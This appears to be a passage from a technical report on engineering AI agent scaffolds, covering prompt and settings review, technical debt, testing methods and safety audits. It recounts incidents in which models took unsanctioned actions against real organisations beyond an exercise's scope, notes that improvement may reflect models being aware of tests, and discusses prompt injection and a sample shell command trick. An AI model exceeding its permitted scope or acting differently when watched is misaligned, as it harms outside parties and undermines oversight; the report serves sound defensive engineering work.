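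Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. If test awareness is the reason, the improvement could disappear whenever a model believes its surroundings are real. In either case, 30% is far too high for a company to rely on the model instead of a correct network setting.

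### Intended access with unstated limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in the same month. AISI had deliberately given its machines internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm.

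According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. It did not explain what the agents could and couldn't do with the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. The problem was made worse in a number of runs by a misconfigured prompt, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. The misconfiguration cannot be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts.

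| | Irregular's exercises | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Unintended | Intended, for downloading tools |
| What the prompt told the agent | That it had no internet access | Which networks were in scope, but not how to use the internet |
| Known runs with unsanctioned actions | Seven of Anthropic's, plus cases at OpenAI and Meta | Ten of 122 |
| How the problem came to light | A search of old transcripts | A security alert about unusual data transfers |
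| Check that would have exposed the fault | A connection test before each run | A comparison of the prompt with the access the agent really had |

A connection test would not have helped AISI, because the connection was supposed to work. Reading transcripts would have been more useful there than at Anthropic. Ten of the 122 runs were affected, so a random sample of 30 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. But reading a sample afterwards can't prevent harm that has already happened. AISI detected the activity through general security monitoring after three days and then contained it within an hour.

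AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within its scope. The finer network controls seem the most promising of these, since an agent that only needs to download tools can be limited to a short list of sites and blocked from posting anything.

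### Grok's prompt and the code that assembles it

Two incidents at xAI involved the text of the instructions given to its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt for these answers without authorisation, and Grok began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

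None of these measures prevented the next failure. At about 11 pm on 7 July, engineers updated code that runs before Grok's model. According to xAI's later statement, the update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions to the prompt. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users posted extremist material, Grok replied with similar material, and some of its posts praised Hitler. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI switched the feature off. The company emphasised that the cause was independent of the language model.

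In May, a person got around the approval process for the prompt. In July, according to xAI, ordinary code added text to the prompt, so nobody had to edit it. Neither a reviewer of the prompt file nor an outsider reading the published version would have seen anything wrong. Approval therefore needs to cover the full text the model receives, after the scaffold has assembled it. The old instructions were also technical debt that should have been deleted long before.

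### A procedure for settings and prompts

**Types and permitted combinations.** Every setting should have a type that allows only meaningful values. For the online shop's coding agent, network access could be `none`, `listed sites` or `open`, and any other value, or a misspelt setting name, would prevent the scaffold from starting. The schema should also reject bad combinations, such as `open` with a stored deployment key. Anthropic introduced a stricter specification of this sort for its training environments in spring 2026, after misconfigurations had caused some training runs to use the model's private reasoning, which the company tries to avoid. According to Anthropic, it froze changes to these environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of the environments for various problems and required all of them to conform to the agreed specification.

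Type checks catch at most about half of the parameter mistakes that Yin and colleagues counted, and they cannot detect a false sentence in a prompt. The other steps have to catch the remaining errors.

**Safe defaults.** If a safety setting is missing or unreadable, the scaffold should use the most restrictive value. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters unless someone has allowed it, so a forgotten setting leaves a machine offline. However, Irregular argues that some hacking tests are unrealistic without internet access, and coding agents often need to download packages. For such work, teams can grant exceptions that name the permitted sites and expire on a fixed date, so nobody has to remember to close them.

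**Approval.** A setting needs the same grade as the code it controls. If the shop's deployment check is grade A, the switch that disables it is also grade A, and two people must approve any change. The agent must not be able to edit its own settings, and nobody should be able to edit the live copy directly, as someone apparently did at xAI. In an emergency, one person should be able to tighten a restriction immediately, but loosening it again should require full approval.

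Approvers can also dismiss warnings too quickly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct automated warnings about training environments as false alarms. A reviewer who overrides a warning on a grade A or B setting should write down the reason, and a second person should read it.

**Version history.** For each run, the scaffold should save its complete configuration, including defaults and values fetched from a server. It should also save the assembled instructions, excluding the user's text, and compute a fingerprint from them, a short code that changes if any character does. Before calling the model, it should compare this fingerprint with the approved one. At xAI, this comparison would have shown a mismatch on the first reply after the July update, if the approved version covered everything the code was meant to add.

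**Checks on what the prompt asserts.** Someone should go through the prompt, mark every statement about the environment and attach a test to each.

| Statement or assumption in the prompt | Test before the run |
|---|---|
| The agent has no internet access | Try outside addresses, name lookups and package services from every machine the agent can reach; all must fail |
| The target company is fictional | Look up its name and similar domain names that day |
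| The task has a solution within its scope | Run a known solution from start to finish |
| The agent can read a folder but not change it | Try to write a file there |
| Deployment requires the developer's approval | Request a deployment without approval; the script must refuse |

If a test fails, the run doesn't start. Long runs need repeat tests at intervals, because somebody may change the network during the run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A 30-second test adds less than 0.1% to the length of a ten-hour run.

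Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

When one company writes the prompt and another runs the machines, a reviewer at either company sees only part of the configuration. Anthropic's staff could read the prompt's sentence about internet access, while Irregular's staff could inspect the network. The two companies need a shared document that lists each statement the prompt makes about the environment and the test that checks it. The company that wrote the prompt should receive the test results before every run.

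## Managing technical debt as the scaffold changes

xAI had abandoned the instructions that got back into Grok's prompt in July 2025, but it had not deleted them. Programmers call such leftovers technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 and that now covers the future cost of shortcuts and tangled design. Taking on debt can be sensible, for example to fix an urgent bug the same day. The team then either pays it off by tidying the code or pays interest, because each later change takes longer and is more likely to break something.

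### How debt builds up around a model

Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that software built around machine learning accumulates debt unusually easily. They drew on experience at Google, reported no measurements, and had in mind models that filter spam or choose advertisements. But much of their argument concerns the code around the model. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which carries data into and out of a general-purpose package. A scaffold contains hardly any machine-learning code, so the argument applies to it even more directly.

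Glue code tends to fit one package so closely that the package becomes hard to replace. In a scaffold, that package is the model. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, had a parser that required every reply to contain labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:". *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program crashed when a user connected a model that answered in ordinary conversation. Sculley and colleagues recommend putting a common interface around each outside package, so that a team can replace the package without rewriting everything that uses it.

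Debt also builds up when other parts of a system start using a component's output without its owners' knowledge. Suppose a scaffold's sandbox writes "permission denied" to a log whenever it blocks a command, and the security team sets up an alarm that counts those words. Later an engineer changes the message to "this folder is read-only". The sandbox still passes all its tests, but the alarm no longer goes off. Sculley and colleagues call a component like this alarm an undeclared consumer. The model is another, because it reads every tool's output and may react to a change in wording that no compiler would flag.

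According to Sculley and colleagues, a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than code, and engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought. Type checks and approvals keep wrong values out of a scaffold's settings, but they don't remove old ones. For example, a permission list might still allow a command for a build tool that the team stopped using a year ago. Engineers leave the line in place because they don't remember why it is there.

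The best-known idea in the paper is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When engineers alter one input to a machine-learning model, the influence of all the other inputs can shift too. A scaffold combines its inputs in the model's context. If a search tool starts returning longer results, the context fills up sooner and the scaffold compacts it earlier. The resulting summary may drop a rule the user typed at the start, even though the engineer never touched the memory component. Even a single line can have wide effects, as Anthropic found when an instruction to be less verbose made Claude Code's work worse.

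### Debt in prompts and agents

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts without owners, tests or documentation, phrases whose purpose no one remembers, and hidden dependence on a particular model version. It argues that prompts are especially deceptive because they are in plain language and so seem self-explanatory. A new engineer can understand the instruction "always read a file before you edit it" without knowing whether somebody added it for a model that the company retired last year.

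The best available count of this debt is in *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025). Aljohani and Do searched 93,142 Python files that use language models for comments in which developers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". They found 6,042 and classified a sample of 998. Prompts accounted for 66, the most of any category specific to language models, ahead of model settings such as temperature (45) and frameworks such as LangChain (43). The five such categories totaled 181, so more than four fifths of the sample was other kinds of debt.

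These figures are weak evidence of how much prompt debt there is. The files date from January 2024, before today's coding agents, and the method finds only debt that a developer noticed and wrote down. It probably misses debt in prompts that nobody owns.

Research on technical debt in agents has so far produced more definitions than measurements. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) extends the concept to memory, tool descriptions and control policies that teams have "patched together faster than they can be validated". *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) adds tight dependence on one model or vendor with no routine for rechecking the system after a change. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) gives the example of agents that run on different prompt or model versions, so results vary between environments. In *Watts and Debts of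 Agentic Frameworks*, Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) found no earlier study of debt that developers admit to in agent software. They have published a plan to count it in five open-source frameworks, at two points at least three months apart.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how scaffolds change. It first compares five open-source coding agents with two established developer tools, Microsoft's VS Code editor and GitHub's command-line program, from March 2025 to February 2026.

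| Project | Releases per week | Median review time | Reported issues closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 3 hours | 54% |
| Codex | 12.4 | 3 hours | 78% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 4 hours | 82% |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 18 hours | 57% |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 4 hours | 69% |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 45 minutes | 89% |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 39 hours | 82% |

The release rates probably include nightly and trial builds. Alibaba's Qwen Code had 288 releases in the period, but only about 44 seem to have been regular releases, roughly one and a half a week. VS Code had the quickest reviews of all, so quick reviews are not unique to scaffolds. Scaffolds differ more in how soon a change reaches users. The coding agents averaged 7 to 14 code changes per release, compared with 52 for GitHub CLI and 421 for VS Code, so colleagues have less time to find a fault before it ships. Most of these agents also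 update themselves or press users to upgrade.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested whether all this activity improves the agents by running 35 successive regular releases of Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, hosted on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench's human-checked set twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. Because the model stayed the same, any lasting change in the results should come from the scaffold.

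The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, averaging 30.5%, and one of the earliest releases scored best. There was no significant trend, though a sample of 50 tasks could miss a modest improvement. The average number of tokens (word fragments) the model processed per task rose from 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. These tokens add to users' bills or count against their usage limits.

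Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to two changes. The text at the start of a run, mainly instructions and tool descriptions, grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more rounds to finish. The scaffold sends the whole history again in every round, so the two multiply. If the opening text has *B* tokens, each round adds *d* and a task takes *n* rounds, the model reads about

*nB* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

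tokens. The first part would grow by 27% (1.08 × 1.18) and the second by about 40%. That falls well short of the 70% increase, so longer tool results or a few very long runs probably explain the rest.

Some of the increases in token use came suddenly. Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after 0.1.4 and also solved 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. It included a rewrite of the search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model. In version 0.3.0, token use rose by 131%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%. (The paper's discussion section gives larger token increases for both versions, but its token counts support the figures given here.) Both releases passed every automated check. Qwen Code had more than 300 tests, but none ran the agent on coding tasks or set a limit on tokens.

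The experiment covers one scaffold and one fairly weak model. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which could put later releases that take more rounds at a disadvantage. Alibaba may also have written the later releases for newer models, in which case testing them with an old model would understate their benefit. That dependence on the model would itself be a form of technical debt, since a scaffold that suits one model may need rework for another.

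Ben Sghaier and colleagues also looked for the components where changes carried most risk. They assigned every changed file to one of ten components and compared the changes with the results. Two stood out:

- **The model connection**, which formats requests and reads replies. When a release mostly added code here, the agent tended to solve fewer tasks than before.
- **Context management**, where additions went with higher token use.

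It makes sense that these two would matter most, because they determine what the model sees. But the statistics are weak. Nine measures of change, ten components and three outcomes allow up to 270 comparisons in each of two analyses. About 13 of them would look significant by chance in each analysis, and the study reports five significant results in one and six in the other. The paper describes a correction for this problem, yet its published p-values for components match the uncorrected ones. The ranking is therefore only a hint about where to test first.

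The experiment could not show whether changes to security components were safe, because it measured only solved tasks, tokens and tool calls, and no task checked whether the scaffold would refuse a forbidden command. The changes looked safe on those measures, and releases in which more of the security work was bug fixing tended to use fewer tokens and tool calls. Removing the permission check might even have improved the results, because the agent would no longer waste rounds on refused commands.

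### What bug reports add

Users see failures that a benchmark misses. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines bug reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had closed by 12 December 2025. Two researchers independently removed duplicates, reports about obsolete features and cases of user error. That left 3,864 bugs: 2,343 in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI. The team developed categories from 600 reports and applied them to the rest.

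About two thirds of the bugs stopped a core function from working properly. Errors in program interfaces, integration or configuration caused 37.3% of the bugs, which fits what Sculley and colleagues wrote about glue code and settings. The part that handles tool calls was affected by 37.6% of the bugs and the part that runs commands by 25%, and these are the parts of a scaffold where a fault can do the most damage.

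Only 66 reports, or 1.7%, were about security. The real share is probably higher, since researchers usually report security flaws privately and users rarely notice a broken safeguard.

Chen and colleagues focused on bugs that occur when a scaffold mishandles a particular reply from the model. They started with 32,373 issues from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and the CrewAI framework, and filtered them to 3,037 with enough discussion to analyse. Two researchers spent about 150 hours each on these and identified 255 such bugs.

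In 108 of the 255, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. Codex, for example, once compacted a conversation into a summary that left out the edits it had already made, then started planning the job again. Gemini CLI once passed the shell a commit message (a short note about a code change) that contained backticks. A shell tries to run text between backticks as a command, so those words disappeared from the message. If they had been a destructive command, the shell would have run it.

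Users and developers often disagreed about whether to fix the scaffold or the model. Users proposed a change to the scaffold or blamed it in 168 of the 255 cases, but developers merged a scaffold fix in only 62. In 39 others, they attributed the problem to the model. One user complained that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file and suggested that the scaffold check the file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Better training may make the mistake rarer, but a version check that works would also catch the remaining cases.

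The scaffold fixes that developers did merge show how reasonable decisions create debt. One removes a label that a model kept putting in front of database queries. Another adds a reminder to the prompt telling the model to format its answer correctly. Each fix deals with one model's habit and may be useless or harmful once the model changes. Companies can avoid some of these problems by designing the scaffold and model together. Replies in an unexpected format caused 39 of the 83 bugs in the two frameworks, which work with many models, but only 10 of the 172 in Codex and Gemini CLI. But a scaffold designed this way depends more heavily on its model.

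Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, studied agents that developers had built for themselves, mostly with frameworks like LangChain. They examined by hand 4,341 posts and code samples from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums, and kept 1,268 that contained usable information about a bug. For most of the material, two doctoral students labelled each item separately and discussed their differences as they went, which helps explain why their final labels agreed almost perfectly. People ask for help mainly when they know something is wrong, so this collection probably contains few silent failures.

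Two of the eleven bug types in their scheme largely concern outside packages. In one, packages conflict, are missing or have the wrong version. In the other, the code refers to a module that is missing, obsolete or only similar in name to the right one. These bugs can appear in a scaffold even if its developers haven't changed its code.

### Keeping debt under control

A team can start with a debt register, a list of known shortcuts with an owner and a reason for each. An engineer who adds a shortcut should enter it in the same code change, while the reason is still fresh. Each entry takes the grade of the component it affects, from A for the most dangerous to D for matters of convenience. For the online shop's coding agent, the register might include these entries:

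| Shortcut | Grade | Reason | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm counts the words "permission denied" in a log | A | The sandbox had no proper way to report blocked commands | Replace within 30 days |
| A switch turns the old deployment script back on | A | Fallback during the move to a new script | Delete after 30 days without problems |
| The scaffold strips a stray label from shell commands | B | The current model sometimes adds one | Re-check with every new model |
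| The shell parser stays on an old version | B | The new version reads quotation marks differently | Resolve within 60 days, or at once if it has a security flaw |
| The prompt repeats "read a file before you edit it" | C | An earlier model guessed at file contents | Re-check with every new model |

Debt in grades A and B needs a firm date for repair because a forgotten shortcut there can disable a protection. Debt in grade D can wait, perhaps forever if nobody needs to change that code again. Teams can find further entries in bug reports. In the study by Islam and colleagues, an AI agent labelled bugs for about one cent each, so a team could afford to have an agent sort all incoming reports by component, with a person checking those that affect guards.

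**Teams should delete dead prompts and switches.** Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $465 million in 45 minutes in 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, engineers had reused an old switch for a new feature but failed to install the new code on one of eight servers. On that server, the switch still activated trading code the firm had stopped using years before. A team should never reuse the name of an old switch, and when it removes a switch, it should also remove the code behind it. Claude Code's leaked source contains dozens of switches, which suggests how quickly they can multiply.

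A team can find candidates for deletion by having the scaffold record which switches and prompt sections each run uses. Sculley and colleagues recommend removing a model's inputs one at a time and measuring what changes, and a team can do the same with prompt sections. *Machine Learning* (2016), a summary of an earlier version of their paper, reports that automatic tracking of a model's inputs let one Google team safely delete thousands of lines of code per quarter.

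Lack of use alone doesn't justify deleting a guard, though. A rule against wiping a disk may go years without blocking anything and still be necessary. For grades A and B, the team should look up the hazard the rule is meant to prevent, and remove the rule only if that hazard no longer exists or another protection covers it.

A scaffold should pin its dependencies by recording the exact version of every outside package, including indirect dependencies, and a hash of its contents. Otherwise two installations of the same release can contain different code. Each package update should then be treated like any other change, with review and tests that match the grade of the component that uses the package.

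Waiting a few days before adopting a new version is usually worthwhile. In September 2025 an attacker added malicious code to several very popular JavaScript packages, and maintainers removed the bad versions within hours, so a team that waited a few days would have avoided them. Urgent security fixes should skip the wait. Pinning also has drawbacks, since old versions keep their known flaws and somebody has to check for updates every week or so.

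If a provider offers fixed model versions, the scaffold should request one by name instead of asking for "the latest". It should also keep a copy of the tool descriptions it receives from other companies' servers. If a description changes, the scaffold can disable that tool until someone has read the new text. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of any input that can change without notice.

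**Teams should re-check workarounds when the model changes.** The register should list each workaround with the model's name and a saved example of the behaviour that made it necessary. Chen and colleagues suggest that tests should replay the exact reply that exposed a bug, because the model may not repeat it. A replay shows whether the scaffold still handles that reply correctly. To learn whether the new model still produces it, the team has to run the original task with the workaround off, enough times to catch a rare failure. The team should run these trials in a sandbox, away from real files and accounts.

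If a workaround only helped the agent finish its task, the team can delete it once the problem it addressed is gone. Checks that protect against harm should stay, even if the new model never triggers them in testing.

Some old workarounds become dangerous with a new model. One LangChain fix loosened a parser for yes-or-no answers to accept replies like "Not relevant (NO)". Suppose a scaffold used a similarly loose parser to read a second model's verdict on whether a command may run. If that model were replaced by one that phrased its answers differently, the parser could mistake a refusal for an approval. For a decision like this, the scaffold should accept only an exact "yes" and treat everything else as a refusal.

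## Testing the scaffold with the model

A scaffold team can check in milliseconds, without calling a model, that a parser accepts an exact "yes" and rejects everything else. But the team has to run a new model many times to learn how often it answers with an exact "yes". Scaffolds therefore need three kinds of test, which differ in how much they involve the model.

| Kind of test | The model | What it can catch | What it misses |
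|---|---|---|---|
| Code test | Absent | Wrong results from code that always treats the same input the same way, such as a path check | Faults that appear only when several components handle a model's reply |
| Scripted test | A stand-in that returns prepared replies | Mishandled replies, lost approvals, bad recovery from errors | Replies nobody thought to script, and how often the real model gives them |
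| Live evaluation | The real model, in the scaffold that users get | Changes in how well and how safely the whole agent works | Small changes, rare events, and faults in guards that the model never triggers |

Agent developers mostly write conventional code tests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents and found conventional tests in 87%, security or safety tests in 61%, and evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in 50%. Only eight projects had tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file to take over the agent) or similar attacks. The study did not assess whether such tests work.

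### A property-based test of a permission rule

In an ordinary code test, a programmer picks an input and specifies the correct output. One such test in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, checks that login text inside a web address can't get a forbidden site past the agent's list of permitted sites. These tests cover only the tricks their author thought of. In a property-based test, the programmer instead states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates inputs that might break it.

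In the clean-up task, suppose the permission check approves every command that starts with `rm -r build/`, where `rm -r` deletes a folder and its contents. The test could work like this:

1. The programmer states the property: if the check approves a command, running that command changes nothing outside `build`.
2. The test creates a small project in a throwaway container, with a `build` folder and a `releases` folder, and takes a fingerprint of everything outside `build`.
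3. It generates a command by adding two parts to `build/`, each drawn at random from `old`, `tmp`, `releases`, `.` (this folder) and `..` (the folder above).
4. If the check approves the command, the test runs it and compares fingerprints.
5. If something outside `build` has changed, the test shortens the command as far as it can while the failure persists, and reports the result.

One of the 25 possible combinations, `build/../releases`, leads out of `build` and deletes the releases. Each attempt has a 4% chance of finding it, so 100 attempts have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.96^100) of finding it at least once.

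The programmer can fix this by checking where a path leads before approving it. If the generator also adds semicolons and second commands, it will soon produce `rm -r build/old; rm -r releases`, the kind of trick that worked on Gemini CLI in 2025. But the test can only catch failures in situations the generator can create. If the generator never creates links, for example, the test will miss that `rm -r build/latest/v1` deletes a release when `build/latest` is a link to `releases`.

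The test looks at the files afterwards instead of parsing the command again, because a second parser could share the first one's mistake. The programmer also needs to test the opposite property, that the check approves harmless commands such as `rm -r build/old`, because otherwise a check that refuses everything would pass.

Random testing proves nothing about untested inputs, but proofs of correctness are rare. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found that many proposals specify their policies formally, yet none proves that the enforcement is correct. A deterministic policy can still repeat the same mistake every time, so *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends that developers test the coverage of such rules and define safety properties for the critical ones.

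### Scripted replies and injected faults

Much of a scaffold runs only after a model has replied. To test this code repeatably, developers replace the model with a stand-in that returns prepared text or tool calls. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines such a stand-in with a recording of each step and automatic checks on the recording. It reports that this was useful for tracing faults to their causes in its case studies, but does not compare the approach quantitatively with other methods.

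*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test the code whose behaviour depends on a model's output. In ten open-source agents, this code made up 22% of the total on average, and the projects' own tests ran only 44% of it. The researchers then inserted small artificial faults, a method called mutation testing, and counted how many made a test fail. On average 34% did, ranging from under 4% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 71% in Kimi Code, a coding agent.

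Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decision points in this code. The existing tests exercised every outcome for only 15 of the 30 policy guards in the sample, and that was the best result for any category. The share was 14% for the code that coordinates agents and 18% for error recovery. They think Kimi Code does well because its developers built reusable parts, such as fake models and local servers that behave like the real ones. OpenClaw's tests also use many stand-ins, but developers have to assemble them again for each situation.

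Xiong and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to write such tests. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of these agents, 88 of them new, for about $82 in model fees. One bug was in Browser Use, which is supposed to remove passwords and keys from an agent's history before saving it. The code handled text, dictionaries and lists, but not a list inside another list, so a key stored there ended up in the saved file. But when the researchers ran the tool on the faulty code behind 250 old bugs, it exposed only 43.

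Scripted tests are especially good for fault injection, in which a tester breaks one part on purpose to see whether the rest copes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies the idea to agents, traces its use on live services to Netflix's "Simian Army". For a scaffold, the most useful part to break is probably the memory. A test for the online shop's coding agent could run as follows:

1. The test sends the developer's request to repair the checkout page, with the rule "never deploy without asking".
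2. The stand-in model asks to read harmless files until the scaffold compacts the conversation.
3. A stand-in summariser returns a summary that looks normal but leaves out the rule.
4. The test captures the next context the scaffold assembles and checks that the rule is in it, word for word.
5. The stand-in model requests a deployment anyway. The test checks that the deployment script refuses and that a dummy site still runs the old version.

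The last two steps test separate protections, and a scaffold can pass either one and fail the other. The same set-up works for other memory faults:

| Injected fault | Required behaviour |
|---|---|
| The summary wrongly states that the developer approved the deployment | The script refuses, because it finds no approval record |
| The summariser times out or returns nothing | The scaffold keeps the old history or stops |
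| Compaction happens between the agent's question and the developer's "yes" | The scaffold ties the "yes" to the version in the question, or asks again |

Before trusting the test, the team should delete the line of code that restores the rule and confirm that the test now fails. The fake summary also has to match the format of a real one. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment on old bugs, seven of the 50 apparent detections were false alarms, typically because a test supplied input the real scaffold would never produce or checked for behaviour that nobody had promised.

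Scripted tests can't show how often the real summariser drops a rule, or whether the real model follows a rule that the scaffold has restored. To find out, the team has to inject the fault while the real model is running. *AgentCheck* (2026) does this by altering what tools return to an agent. Five agent configurations passed 92% of the tests with faults in running a tool, but only 48% of those with faults in the data it returned. This is probably because a failed tool usually produces an error message, while wrong data, like a summary with a missing rule, can look normal.

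### Running the real model

With a real model, the same input can lead to different actions each time. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that a tester can no longer demand one exact output, and that a single pass or failure may be luck. Testers need to check whether the agent passes often enough and whether its pass rate has dropped since the last version. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes catching such drops, after a change to a prompt, tool or model, as the main purpose of an evaluation suite.

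The tester also has to decide what counts as passing. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) combines such outcome tests with process tests, which check, for example, the order of tool calls or whether the agent asked for confirmation. The deployment rule needs both kinds of test, because if the agent tries to deploy and the script refuses, the site is unharmed but the team should still know about the attempt. General-purpose test programs have no built-in way to check a sequence of actions or their side effects, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), so scaffold teams often have to write those checks themselves.

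### When a scaffold changes the question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison of safety scores with and without a scaffold. Six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, answered up to 2,617 questions each, once directly and once through each of three simple scaffolds. The questions came from four benchmarks that measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

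| Condition | How it works | Safe answers | Difference from direct access, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | One call to the model | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons and may use a calculator, a text search or a notepad | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 |

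Gringras calculated the differences before rounding. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within two points of direct access, the study's preset margin for treating two conditions as equivalent. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but when the model split a question for map-reduce, it usually passed on the parts without the answer options. In a sample of 423 calls that worked on those parts, only eight contained anything that looked like an option. The final call saw the options but had to match them to work done without them. Gringras then put the options back into every call for 200 questions. Four of the five models in this test regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 regained nothing.

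Much of the fall therefore came from the scaffold changing the question, not from the models becoming less careful. Something similar happens when compaction drops a user's rule. A scaffold team can look for such faults with little effort by recording what each model call receives and checking that nothing essential is missing.

The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But scaffolds had large effects on individual models, which cancelled out in the overall figure. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averages also hid changes within a benchmark. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold made models slightly better at recognising when a passage didn't contain the answer to a question about bias, but their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%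 when the passage did contain it.

The reassuring result for ReAct is weaker than it looks because that scaffold calls the model again only if the model uses a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the recorded cases. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, much as it would have without the scaffold.

The experiment is good evidence that a bare model's safety score may not hold inside a scaffold, and that a team should test each combination of model and scaffold it plans to release. The benchmarks grade answers to questions, and the agents had no files to delete and no site to deploy to, so the experiment is not evidence about harmful actions. These small research scaffolds also lacked the permission checks, sandboxes and long-term memory of a product like Codex.

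### Auditing what agents do along the way

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, tested actions instead of answers. Their method, HarnessAudit, records every tool call, every use of data and every message between agents, then checks three properties:

- **Boundary compliance:** the agents use only the tools and records their roles require, and share information only with those entitled to it.
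- **Execution fidelity:** they complete the task through valid steps.
- **System stability:** they keep doing both when a tool fails, the request is vague or a tool's output contains hidden instructions.

The 210 tasks cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each is an ordinary request, such as processing a refund, but the agents can also reach something they shouldn't touch, such as another customer's record. Most tasks run on simulated services, and a team of agents with different roles shares each one. Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scaffold, with seven models in OpenClaw, two in Claude Code and one in Codex.

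All ten combinations scored poorly. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies boundary compliance by a weighted average of the other results, so an agent can't make up for violations by finishing the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw scored highest, at 0.41. The paper's text gives the best score as 0.32, but its results table lists 0.41, which also fits its formula. Agents most often went wrong by using a reasonable tool on data they shouldn't have used. Hidden instructions did the most damage, and no combination scored above 0.24 for stability against them.

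Three models ran in both OpenClaw and their own maker's scaffold:

| Model | Scaffold | Task completion | Boundary compliance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
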